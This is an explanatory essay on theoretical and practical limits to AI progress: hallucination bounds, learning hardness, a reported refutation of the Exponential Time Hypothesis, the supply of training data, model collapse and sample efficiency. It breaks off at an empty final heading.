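Language models come closer to meeting the assumptions of a theorem that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts. Leaving out some small terms, it states that

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once in training − miscalibration

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often the statements are true, so that 70% of the statements to which it assigns a probability of 70% are true. Miscalibration measures how far a model departs from this. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a calibrated model that always answers will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

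The proof uses the Good-Turing estimate, which says that the share of facts appearing exactly once in the training data is roughly the probability that the next fact doesn't appear there at all. A calibrated model has to give about that much probability in total to claims missing from its training data. Nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods, because nothing in the training data separates the true claims from the far more numerous false ones that sound equally plausible.

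A model can avoid the bound by declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues pointed out that a program that answers a fixed list of questions correctly and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes a false statement. They argued that common tests discourage this, because a wrong answer and a refusal both score zero, so guessing can only help. If a wrong answer lost three points and a right one earned one, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% sure. A model can also avoid the bound by looking up a birthday instead of recalling it. The theorem therefore rules out perfection for a calibrated model that always answers from memory, but such a model can still be useful, and developers can let it decline to answer or look facts up.

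### Whether human-like behavior is too hard to learn

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argued for the much stronger claim that no practical method can learn human-like behavior from data. In their formal version, a learner receives examples of situations and suitable behavior, and must find a program below a given size that behaves suitably at least slightly more often than chance. They proved that this is intractable, meaning the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

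The proof shows that a fast learner could solve a class of famously hard problems. It builds on a theorem by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara, which shows how to turn any problem in that class into a set of examples. A short program fits the examples perfectly if the original problem has a solution, but no short program does noticeably better than chance if it has none. A learner that could always find a good program would therefore reveal whether the problem has a solution.

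This result would rule out useful systems, because it covers even those that do only slightly better than guessing. But it concerns a single method that must work for every set of examples that a program can generate efficiently, including sets built to be hard. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about how the examples are distributed. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behavior is one of the hard cases, and accounting for the patterns that a particular learning system learns most readily.

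Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also intractable in the worst case, as far as anyone knows, yet researchers have solved an example with 85,900 stops. Language models already predict human text far better than chance. Their success suggests that human text is not one of the hard cases, though it doesn't contradict a theorem about how difficulty grows. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish that current methods will never reproduce human thinking, though they could still be right about that.

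### When a hardness conjecture fails

The theorem also depends on a conjecture. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most researchers believe that some NP problems are not in P, but nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues assume a slightly stronger version, that even algorithms that make random choices can't solve some NP problems in polynomial time.

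A related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, failed in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem that gives n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them, and asks whether any setting satisfies the whole list. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held that for some constant c above zero, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in about 2^(cn) steps, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) sets out. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed it around 25 years earlier. Beame's *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* still described exponential difficulty as a reasonable conjecture in 2024.

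On October 26 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. A computer checked OpenAI's proof in Lean, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) states the new running time as 2^(O(n/√log n)) when the number of conditions is proportional to n, so the exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n once n is large enough. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long publicly doubted the hypothesis, said he felt vindicated, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

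The new algorithms have had little practical effect so far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type bring no gain on general 3-SAT problems until the number of variables reaches about 2^6000, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The new algorithms are also much slower than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

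The refutation does affect arguments that problems such as 3-SAT need exponential time. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover and independent set, two standard problems about networks, among those that now have faster algorithms. It finds no such speedup for several problems whose solutions must form a connected network. Many of the old results may still hold in a weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual proofs still work under an older hypothesis, which rules out only running times of 2^(n^(1−ε)) for a constant ε above zero. The new algorithms are slower than that, so they don't contradict it.

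One argument about the design of language models has also lost its support. In a transformer, every token can draw on every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for this step. In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved that if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no method can do this calculation accurately in much less time when the numbers involved are large enough. That hypothesis implies the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation of the ordinary one refutes it too. A much faster method might therefore exist, though the refutation doesn't provide one.

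The theorems about robustness, no free lunch and facts seen once don't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its failure doesn't affect them. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem also stands, because the conjecture it assumes is weaker and remains open. But that conjecture supports only the claim that learning takes more than polynomial time, which could still be less than exponential time. For a problem of size 1,000, a running time of n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰ steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. Both grow faster than any polynomial, but the claim that learning human-like behavior takes exponential time needs a further assumption.

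## The supply of training data

Training sets have grown much faster than people write new text, though no theorem limits how much data developers can collect. Language models learn mainly from text that people published for other people to read, and Epoch AI has tried to estimate when developers will have used all of it.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started with the web pages that search engines index, which hold roughly 500 trillion tokens. They lowered this figure because much web text is too poor to train on, then raised it because a model can learn from the same text more than once. For example, if a fifth of the indexed text is good enough and repetition triples its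 value for training, the stock is 500 × 0.2 × 3 = 300 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, learned from 15 trillion tokens. If the trend had continued from there, one training set would have reached the size of the whole stock on these dates:

| Usable stock | Compared with Llama 3 | Years of growth | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
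| 100 trillion | 6.7 times | 2.2 | mid-2026 |
| 300 trillion | 20 times | 3.4 | late 2027 |
| 1,000 trillion | 67 times | 4.8 | early 2029 |

The published forecast is wider, with a median of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Only half of it extrapolates the trend, and the other half calculates how much data future computing budgets will require. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, and the usual ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, so training on D tokens takes C = 6 × D × D/20 operations, which gives D = √(20C/6). Epoch AI expected a budget of 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028, which would require about 400 trillion tokens. Developers who train smaller models on more text would reach the limit sooner, in 2027 with five times the usual number of tokens per parameter and in 2025 with a hundred times.

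Developers could still make progress at that point by enlarging their models. In the Chinchilla formula, the size term would keep shrinking while the data term stayed at 410.7/(3 × 10¹⁴)^0.28, or about 0.036. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that larger models could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computation before progress levelled off. That plateau would be a structural barrier to scaling on public text, but a new source of data could remove it.

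In the first version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) made a forecast that proved too pessimistic. They expected developers to use up high-quality text by about 2024, and almost certainly before 2027, and estimated the stock at no more than 17 trillion words, or about 21 trillion tokens. The estimate rose fivefold when carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models better than collections of books and papers. Training on the same text more than once raised it another two to five times. Starting from about 10 trillion tokens, these increases give 100 to 250 trillion. The stock therefore depends partly on how well developers can use the text that exists.

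### Where matters stand in late 2026

Published training sets are still far below 300 trillion tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the larger of its newest models on 33 trillion, according to its paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That is 2.2 times as many as Llama 3 was trained on about two years earlier, or growth of about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, a training set would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2031, or around the end of 2028 at the old rate of 2.4 times a year.

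The leading American laboratories don't publish these figures and may be much closer to the limit. In *A Stargate for Data*, the AI researcher Will DePue writes that AI is already entering a "data-limited regime". More text doesn't guarantee a better model, either. xAI trained Grok 4 on more text than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

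Publishers have also closed part of the web to AI crawlers. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. 404 Media's *The backlash against AI scraping is real and measurable* reports on a 2024 audit of 14,000 websites. About 5% of them had changed this file to exclude AI crawlers, but 28% of the most actively maintained sources had. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites* found higher rates among 100 leading news sites, where 81% of the American sites and 77% of the British ones block crawlers that gather training data. Search Engine Journal reports that 75% of these sites block Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers use, while only 46% block Google's training crawler.

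These blocks probably reduce quality more than quantity. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites exclude at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites, so a company that respects the requests will collect a worse mix of news. But robots.txt is only a request. A company can ignore it or buy the pages from somebody else, and it doesn't delete copies that developers already have.

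### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. Developers face a shortage of quantity when they have some data of a given kind but not enough. Chinese text, for example, makes up 1.3% of web content, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026). If its share of tokens is the same, the indexed web contains about 6.5 trillion tokens of Chinese, a fifth of what DeepSeek used in all languages.

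A shortage of quality means the data show a skill, but not at a high enough level. The web is full of worked mathematics, for instance, but has few careful step-by-step solutions to very hard problems, and more homework answers wouldn't make up for that lack.

Data lack coverage of a skill when they don't show it at all. Many finished financial spreadsheets are online, but hardly anyone publishes a record of how an analyst built one, including the wrong turns. Much expert work is similarly undocumented. Robotics has the same problem because neither text nor ordinary video records how hard a hand grips a cup, so developers often have to collect such data by having people steer robots. A person reading 250 words a minute would take about 800 million hours to read Llama 3's training text. A thousand robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 400 years to record that many hours.

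DePue argues that better learning methods can't replace information that nobody recorded. This is clearly true of particular facts, such as a company's unwritten rules for approving a loan, but less clearly true of general skills, which a good learner might work out from related examples or from practice.

### Using the same text again

The easiest response to a shortage of training text is to train on the same text several times. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to four passes worked nearly as well as training on the same amount of new text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of each repeated token. They trained small models for several passes and calculated how much new text a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss in one pass. If two passes over 100 billion tokens work as well as one pass over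 190 billion, the second pass replaces 90 billion new tokens, so each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a new one.

In their experiments, a token in a second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new tokens. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a new one after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. At that value, five passes are worth 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as much as one pass, and ten passes are worth 5.5 times as much. These results roughly agree with Epoch AI's assumption that repetition multiplies the stock of training data by two to five.

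Training a model on the same text too many times makes it worse. When Chai and Xiong limited the text to a billion tokens, the best number of passes over it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Their fitted formula also predicts that beyond some point extra computation raises the loss, whether it goes into a larger model or more passes. A fixed supply of text is therefore a structural barrier for that training recipe. The models in the study were small, though; DeepSeek's largest model has 800 times as many parameters as the largest of them. Other recipes can also get more out of a fixed supply of text when computation is plentiful.

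### Pictures, filters and rewritten text

Villalobos and colleagues concluded that existing stocks of pictures and video were too small to prevent a shortage of training data. Even doubling the total stock would delay the shortage by only about ten months if training sets grew 2.4-fold a year (log 2 / log 2.4 = 0.79 years). Private messages and closed social media could raise the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens before any adjustment for quality, but they would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and using them would seriously violate people's privacy. Pictures are valuable more for their coverage than their volume, since they show things that writers leave out. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that Moonshot AI trained on about 15 trillion mixed text and image tokens, and reports that training on both together improved language as well as vision.

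Filtering raises the quality of training data but leaves less of it. A developer who keeps only the best tenth of a collection has to repeat that tenth ten times to fill the same training run, and later passes improve the model less. Developers can avoid some of this loss by having a language model rewrite the texts, for example by turning a textbook chapter into questions and answers. The next model then trains on the same material in different words, although rewriting can't add facts that the original lacks. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains the rewriting model to stay faithful to the source and to produce versions the new model can still learn from, and reports continued improvement from a fixed collection.

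### Model collapse

Rewritten text is a form of synthetic data, meaning data that models or simulators produce. Such data is plentiful. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But if each model learns only from the previous model's output, quality and variety can decline over the generations, a decline researchers call model collapse.

Suppose a training set has 100 captions, each naming a different bird. A model learns exactly how often each bird appears and writes 100 new captions, picking a bird at random each time. The chance that it never picks a particular bird is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63 birds remain. The next model learns only from the new captions. It can't name the missing birds, and by chance it leaves out some of the others. About 47 birds remain after the second round, 37 after the third and 16 after the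 tenth, although every model learned the frequencies in its training data exactly.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, replaced the articles with text the model wrote, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The Asia Business Daily's *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까* compares the process to photocopying photocopies until nobody can recognize the picture. The decline was much milder when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

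Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers add synthetic data to real data and don't throw the real data away. If the original bird captions stay in the training set, no bird can disappear from it. The researchers also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a simple weighted sum to noisy data. If each synthetic set replaces the last one, the error after n generations is n times the original error. If the sets accumulate, it is at most

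1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original. The nth set makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its random errors shift the fit by only 1/n as much, and the squared error by 1/n². The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original with replacement and at most 1.55 times with accumulation. Small language models and image generators followed the same pattern in their experiments.

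The reply is convincing about collapse, since developers can keep their old copies of the web. It doesn't show that synthetic data can replace new human text, because in the regression model the extra data never reduce the error. Synthetic data are more useful when something other than the model that generated them adds information, such as an expert's correction or a program that checks answers.

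### Paid experts and checked answers

Hiring people to write ordinary text would be a very expensive way to get large amounts of training data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, less than a third of the existing stock, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Experts can supply quality and coverage rather than quantity. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, according to Forethought. DePue estimates that AI companies spend roughly $7 billion a year with outside data suppliers. If experts were paid $100 an hour and wrote 40 words a minute, this would buy about 210 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the text DeepSeek used. AI companies also buy old books, in orders of up to a million, according to TMTPost's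 *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026). A million books of 100,000 words each contain only about 125 billion tokens, so these purchases also make more sense as a source of quality than of quantity.

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers produces training data that no person wrote. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (1 − 0.95^64). If it succeeds once in a million attempts, it will almost never have a success to learn from, and if it always succeeds, it learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that a model can solve only sometimes, and DePue writes that hard ones are running short.

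This method has become a standard part of training. DeepSeek trained separate models for areas such as mathematics and coding, first on high-quality examples and then with reinforcement learning. It then combined them into one model. Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2 in both real and artificial environments, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), much as Waymo trains its software in simulated traffic. Because a solution is often easier to check than to find, the resulting data can be better than what an expert would have written.

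A program can check a proof in Lean or run code, but it can't easily tell whether a lawyer's strategy was wise. The method therefore helps least with much of the undocumented expert work for which data are scarcest. Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to other work, but Forethought judges that this transfer is still fairly limited.

### Better data or better training recipes

The effect of a data shortage also depends on how much past progress came from data. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argued that data explain most of the gains credited to algorithms, and suggested experiments to check. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran such an experiment on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe (a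 network design and its training settings) and one public collection of text. They trained models using combinations of recipes and collections, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They calculated how much computation each improvement saved in reaching the same score.

Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 text came from the whole web, and a trained classifier selected the pages most likely to improve a model.

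Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Their other figures suggest more overlap. If the savings were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold over the six years, but the 2025 recipe and text together gave a saving of only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

The experiment's largest training runs were also very small, at 10¹⁹ operations, about one 60,000th of Chinchilla's. Small models benefit more from filtering because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. Many improvements in recipes keep very large training runs stable, so they have little effect in small ones. The choice of tests mattered too. A varied collection that included scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions did worse than the 2019 Reddit pages, probably because the tests used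 general English. The figure of 3.24 may therefore be quite wrong for the largest models, though data probably do matter greatly for them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that models kept improving over a year in which training computation grew little, and gives better data as the likelier explanation.

If good data runs short, pretraining could lose its main source of improvement. Most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same archive, Common Crawl, and developers can improve the selection only so far. A tenfold saving in computation takes about five years with better data and recipes combined (1.57-fold a year), but would take about eleven with better recipes alone (1.24-fold a year). Progress in AI as a whole might slow less than pretraining, because many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning. Synthetic data could also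 make up some of the difference in pretraining, but Patel and Han did not test how well it works.

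## How much data a machine needs to learn

Developers who run short of data can collect more or build systems that learn more from what they have. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of skill, and people are far more sample-efficient than language models at most things. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that scaling current models can't close this gap.

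### A lifetime of words

Patel reasons from three claims to a conclusion:

- By adulthood, a person has heard and read about 200 million words.
- A frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.
- Even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data.
- People must therefore learn along a different curve from the one that the scaling law describes.

Patel's lifetime total for people is reasonable. A person who takes in 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day reaches 210 million words in 18 years. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) cites a similar estimate of about 100 million words by age 13. DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens are about 165,000 times Patel's total.

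A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel says that even if the teenager's earlier life counts as training, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Assuming an average of 30 mph, Tesla's supervised system took about 330 million hours to drive 10 billion miles, or 3,600 times as long. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles took only about 100 times as long, so Patel's claim holds for Waymo only if its simulated miles are included.

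Patel also points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, while robots haven't learned complex, open-ended work from millions of hours of recorded demonstrations. If a person can make the same robot do a job, its arms and motors are evidently good enough, and it lacks a way to learn the job.

### What an infinitely large model would save

In the scaling law, the part of the loss above the floor is the size term, A/N^a, plus the data term, B/D^b. Making a model 1% larger and its training set 1% smaller leaves the computation about the same. It lowers the size term by about a percent of its value and raises the data term by about b percent of its value. At the best balance of size and data, these changes cancel out:

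a × size term = b × data term

The two terms together are therefore (1 + b/a) times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term can grow to that total without raising the loss. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^b, the model needs less data by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded exponents, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, give 1.84^3.51, or about 8.5. The corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give 7.1. Muennighoff and colleagues' *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of web text, with both exponents set equal at 0.3527, which also gives 7.1. Dividing DeepSeek's 165,000-fold gap by 8.5 still leaves a gap of about 19,000-fold.

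Fitted formulas can mislead when they are extended this far. In tests on four published sets of training runs, *Ambiguous Fits* found formulas that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit, but their predictions of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. But if the two exponents were equal, they would have to be about 0.06 for an infinitely large model to save a factor of 165,000, and none of the three fits comes close to that. The recommended balance of model size and data has also held up well, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025).

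A bigger problem is that many models are far from this balance. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that developers train some small models on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times the usual ratio. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, most of the loss above the floor comes from the size term. An infinitely large model could match its loss with about 80 times less data under the original constants, or 175 times less under the corrected ones. So developers' preference for small models explains part of the gap. But 15 trillion tokens are 75,000 times a person's 200 million words, so even the infinitely large model would need 400 to 900 times as much data as a person.

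Size may matter even more for cars. The LessWrong essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that the computer in many Teslas has room for about 32 billion parameters, while a human brain has about 150 trillion synapses. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, which is very uncertain, the car's network is more than 4,000 times smaller than the brain.

The formula also measures only how well a model predicts text, which language models already did better than people in 2022, according to the same essay. A person who has read 200 million words never reaches a frontier model's loss, so the scaling law can't be used to measure how much more efficient people are at reasoning or driving. Patel's calculation shows that making models larger won't by itself let them learn from as little text as a person reads, but the size of the human advantage depends on the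 skill.

### What counts as training

Some critics of such comparisons say that evolution trained the brain long before birth. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs, each one of four letters, amount to 0.75 gigabytes. A frontier model, which he roughly puts at 5 trillion parameters, takes up 10,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Patel thinks evolution instead found good settings for learning and good goals to learn from. If he is right, people learn by a better method than machines do, and it is compact enough that researchers might find it.

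People also bring knowledge from earlier life to every new task. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the ladders, monsters and other familiar objects in a simple video game. Players took less than two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the disguised version. Comparing a person with a network that starts from random parameters therefore exaggerates the difference in learning ability.

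Patel avoids this problem by comparing an educated person with an already trained model. A programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI developers collect examples from hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to have. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do it once or twice.

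Children also learn from what they see and hear. The LessWrong essay estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second. At that rate, a 12-year-old who has been awake for 200 million seconds has received 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 15 times the information in the model's 40 trillion tokens of text.

But the amount of visual data can't explain why people learn so well. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, commented on the essay that sight probably supplies over 99% of sensory data, yet people born blind are as capable as anyone else except where sight matters directly. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. This second example is weaker because signing is also language. Blind and deaf children can still handle objects, choose what to explore, and see or feel what happens, so other kinds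 of experience may matter a great deal even if the volume of data doesn't.

Language models can also learn from what appears in a conversation, without further training. After one example of a new notation, or one reading of a program's documentation, a model can often use it correctly. This is called in-context learning, and it is sample-efficient by any ordinary definition. GPT-6 Astra, in a set-up adapted to it, usually needed fewer actions than the median person on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. Patel's claim about training is still correct, because the model needed a huge amount of data before it could learn this way. But a user who cares only about how quickly the finished model picks up a new task may see no human advantage.

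In-context learning doesn't change a model's parameters, so what the model learns is lost unless it or its software keeps a record. In a test by Epoch AI, agents play the opening of a game ten times. Whenever the software condenses the record of their play, they have to rely on their own notes for specific details. Only the Claude Fable models did significantly better when the software let the record grow longer before condensing it, so most models apparently gained little from having access to more of their past play.

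Byrnes proposes a fairer comparison for driving, in which a general learning program first gets the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, and then 30 hours in a car. He argues that no existing program could learn to drive this way, because Waymo and Tesla would have用 this much easier method if it worked. The essay's author replied that a greatly enlarged version of an existing method would have about a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person, given about two years of varied driving. If that means two years of continuous driving, it is nearly 600 times the teenager's 30 hours, so much of the gap would remain even if this optimistic guess is right.

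### Moving the curve

Researchers have found ways of training that shift the curve, at least for small datasets. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, about as many as the words in Patel's human lifetime, with no limit on computation. When they used the standard recipe and repeated the text too often or made the model too large, it overfitted, learning details of its training text that didn't help with new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The infinite-model calculation leaves out overfitting, so it overestimates how well the standard recipe works.

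The first remedy was stronger regularization, which discourages a model from fitting accidental details. It took the form of weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it back up, so the model retains frequent patterns better than accidental ones. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, results kept improving as models grew, and the fitted curve implied that an infinitely large model would match the standard recipe's best result with 2.29 times less data.

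The researchers gained more from ensembles, which are groups of models trained separately from different random starting points, whose predictions are averaged. Each model makes some mistakes that the others don't, and averaging reduces these. Three models with 300 million parameters each beat the predicted result for a single model of infinite size. According to the fitted curves, combining infinitely many models of infinite size would take 5.17 times less data than the standard recipe. The best ensemble the researchers trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, took 3.75 times less.

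Running many models for every answer takes a lot of compute, so they also used distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of existing ones. Eight models with 300 million parameters each generated text, and a new model of the same size trained on that text together with the original. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even a single model's output improved a new model of the same size, without the collapse that can follow when synthetic text replaces real text.

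Kim and colleagues saved more data when they trained an existing Llama model further on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion, which they report as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But the single model used the original training settings. Better settings had raised a single model's score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, so they might also have improved the score of the model trained on 73 billion.

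Other groups have continued this work in contests with fixed data, such as Slowrun, where participants train on 100 million tokens with as much computation as they like. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched the performance that would normally take a billion tokens, or ten times as much data. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) raised that factor to 12.9. They saved many versions of a model during each training run, had each version learn partly from the one before, and combined the versions with weights chosen on separate text. Kim and colleagues used a different standard recipe for comparison, so these results don't show that the factor has risen from 5 to 13.

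*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, October 2026) gives formulas for choosing the settings in advance. They set the weight decay for each model size and number of passes, and divide the computation between larger models, more passes and more models. An earlier recipe for 100 million tokens did worse once the computation passed about 10¹⁹ operations. The loss fell from 3.35 under that recipe to below 3.20 with the formulas, which is like choosing among 24.5 equally likely tokens instead of 28.5. The largest runs used 10²⁰ operations, about 33,000 times as much as one pass over the same text with a model of the usual size. Developers could not afford the computation for anything like that ratio on trillions of tokens.

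The BabyLM challenge comes closer to a child's experience by limiting training to at most 10 million or 100 million words, which models may go through up to ten times. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth edition, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) tested using the same layer up to 32 times in a row, which adds computation without adding many parameters. Trained on about 10 million words, the best version averaged 46.2% on three language tests, compared with 45.1% for the best standard model. Presenting texts in order of difficulty has brought little improvement in the contest.

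These results show that the amount of data a machine needs can be reduced, but so far only by a modest factor. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that loss fell with more data at almost the same rate under all three recipes, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. The better recipes therefore save a roughly constant share of the data at every scale. It would take more than seven successive 5.17-fold savings to close a 165,000-fold gap.

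### Whether AI could find a better way to learn

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in September 2026 that AI systems could close the gap themselves once they match human researchers at improving AI. They could search inside a data center for an algorithm that learns from few examples. This research would not need ever more data, because every experiment can use the same data. The human brain shows that such an algorithm is possible.

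Forethought's argument depends on distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can train a network to master either game. Likewise, researchers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. An algorithm developed on computer tasks might therefore learn most other jobs from about as much data as a person needs. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience per occupation to learn from.

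The paper suggests that better training algorithms, better in-context learning, synthetic data or entirely new methods could make models as sample-efficient as people. It leaves open whether training from scratch will ever do so, because it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved. It predicts that in-context learning will work, though models will probably have to reason in internal vectors rather than words.

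Forethought also concedes that AI systems doing research would have trouble understanding their own discoveries. Current models understand the transformer because people have written millions of posts and programs about it, and no such record would exist for a newly invented method. Better data would also become harder to make once AI systems surpassed the best human experts. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time needed, but it accepts that data shortages could significantly delay the point at which AI can take over the research.

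*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) had made the most serious objection to this plan four months earlier. Like DePue, Reed argues that a more efficient learner gains nothing from work that nobody recorded, and he thinks this applies to most tasks. He also doubts that AI researchers in a data center could identify the best learning algorithm without real problems to test it on. As a warning, he notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular coding benchmark.

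Recording people at work would answer part of this objection, if companies agreed to share the recordings. For the rest, Forethought proposes developing an algorithm on some computer tasks and testing it on very different ones, along with a few real-world tasks. Success on those tests would be good evidence that the algorithm could learn work with quick results, but much weaker evidence for work such as running a company or negotiating a treaty, where the results can take years. A thousand four-month recordings would contain over 300 years of activity, but none would show how a decision turned out five years later. Forethought makes a good case that a better algorithm can be found, but a weaker case that AI could then quickly learn every kind of work.

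### When inefficient learning pays

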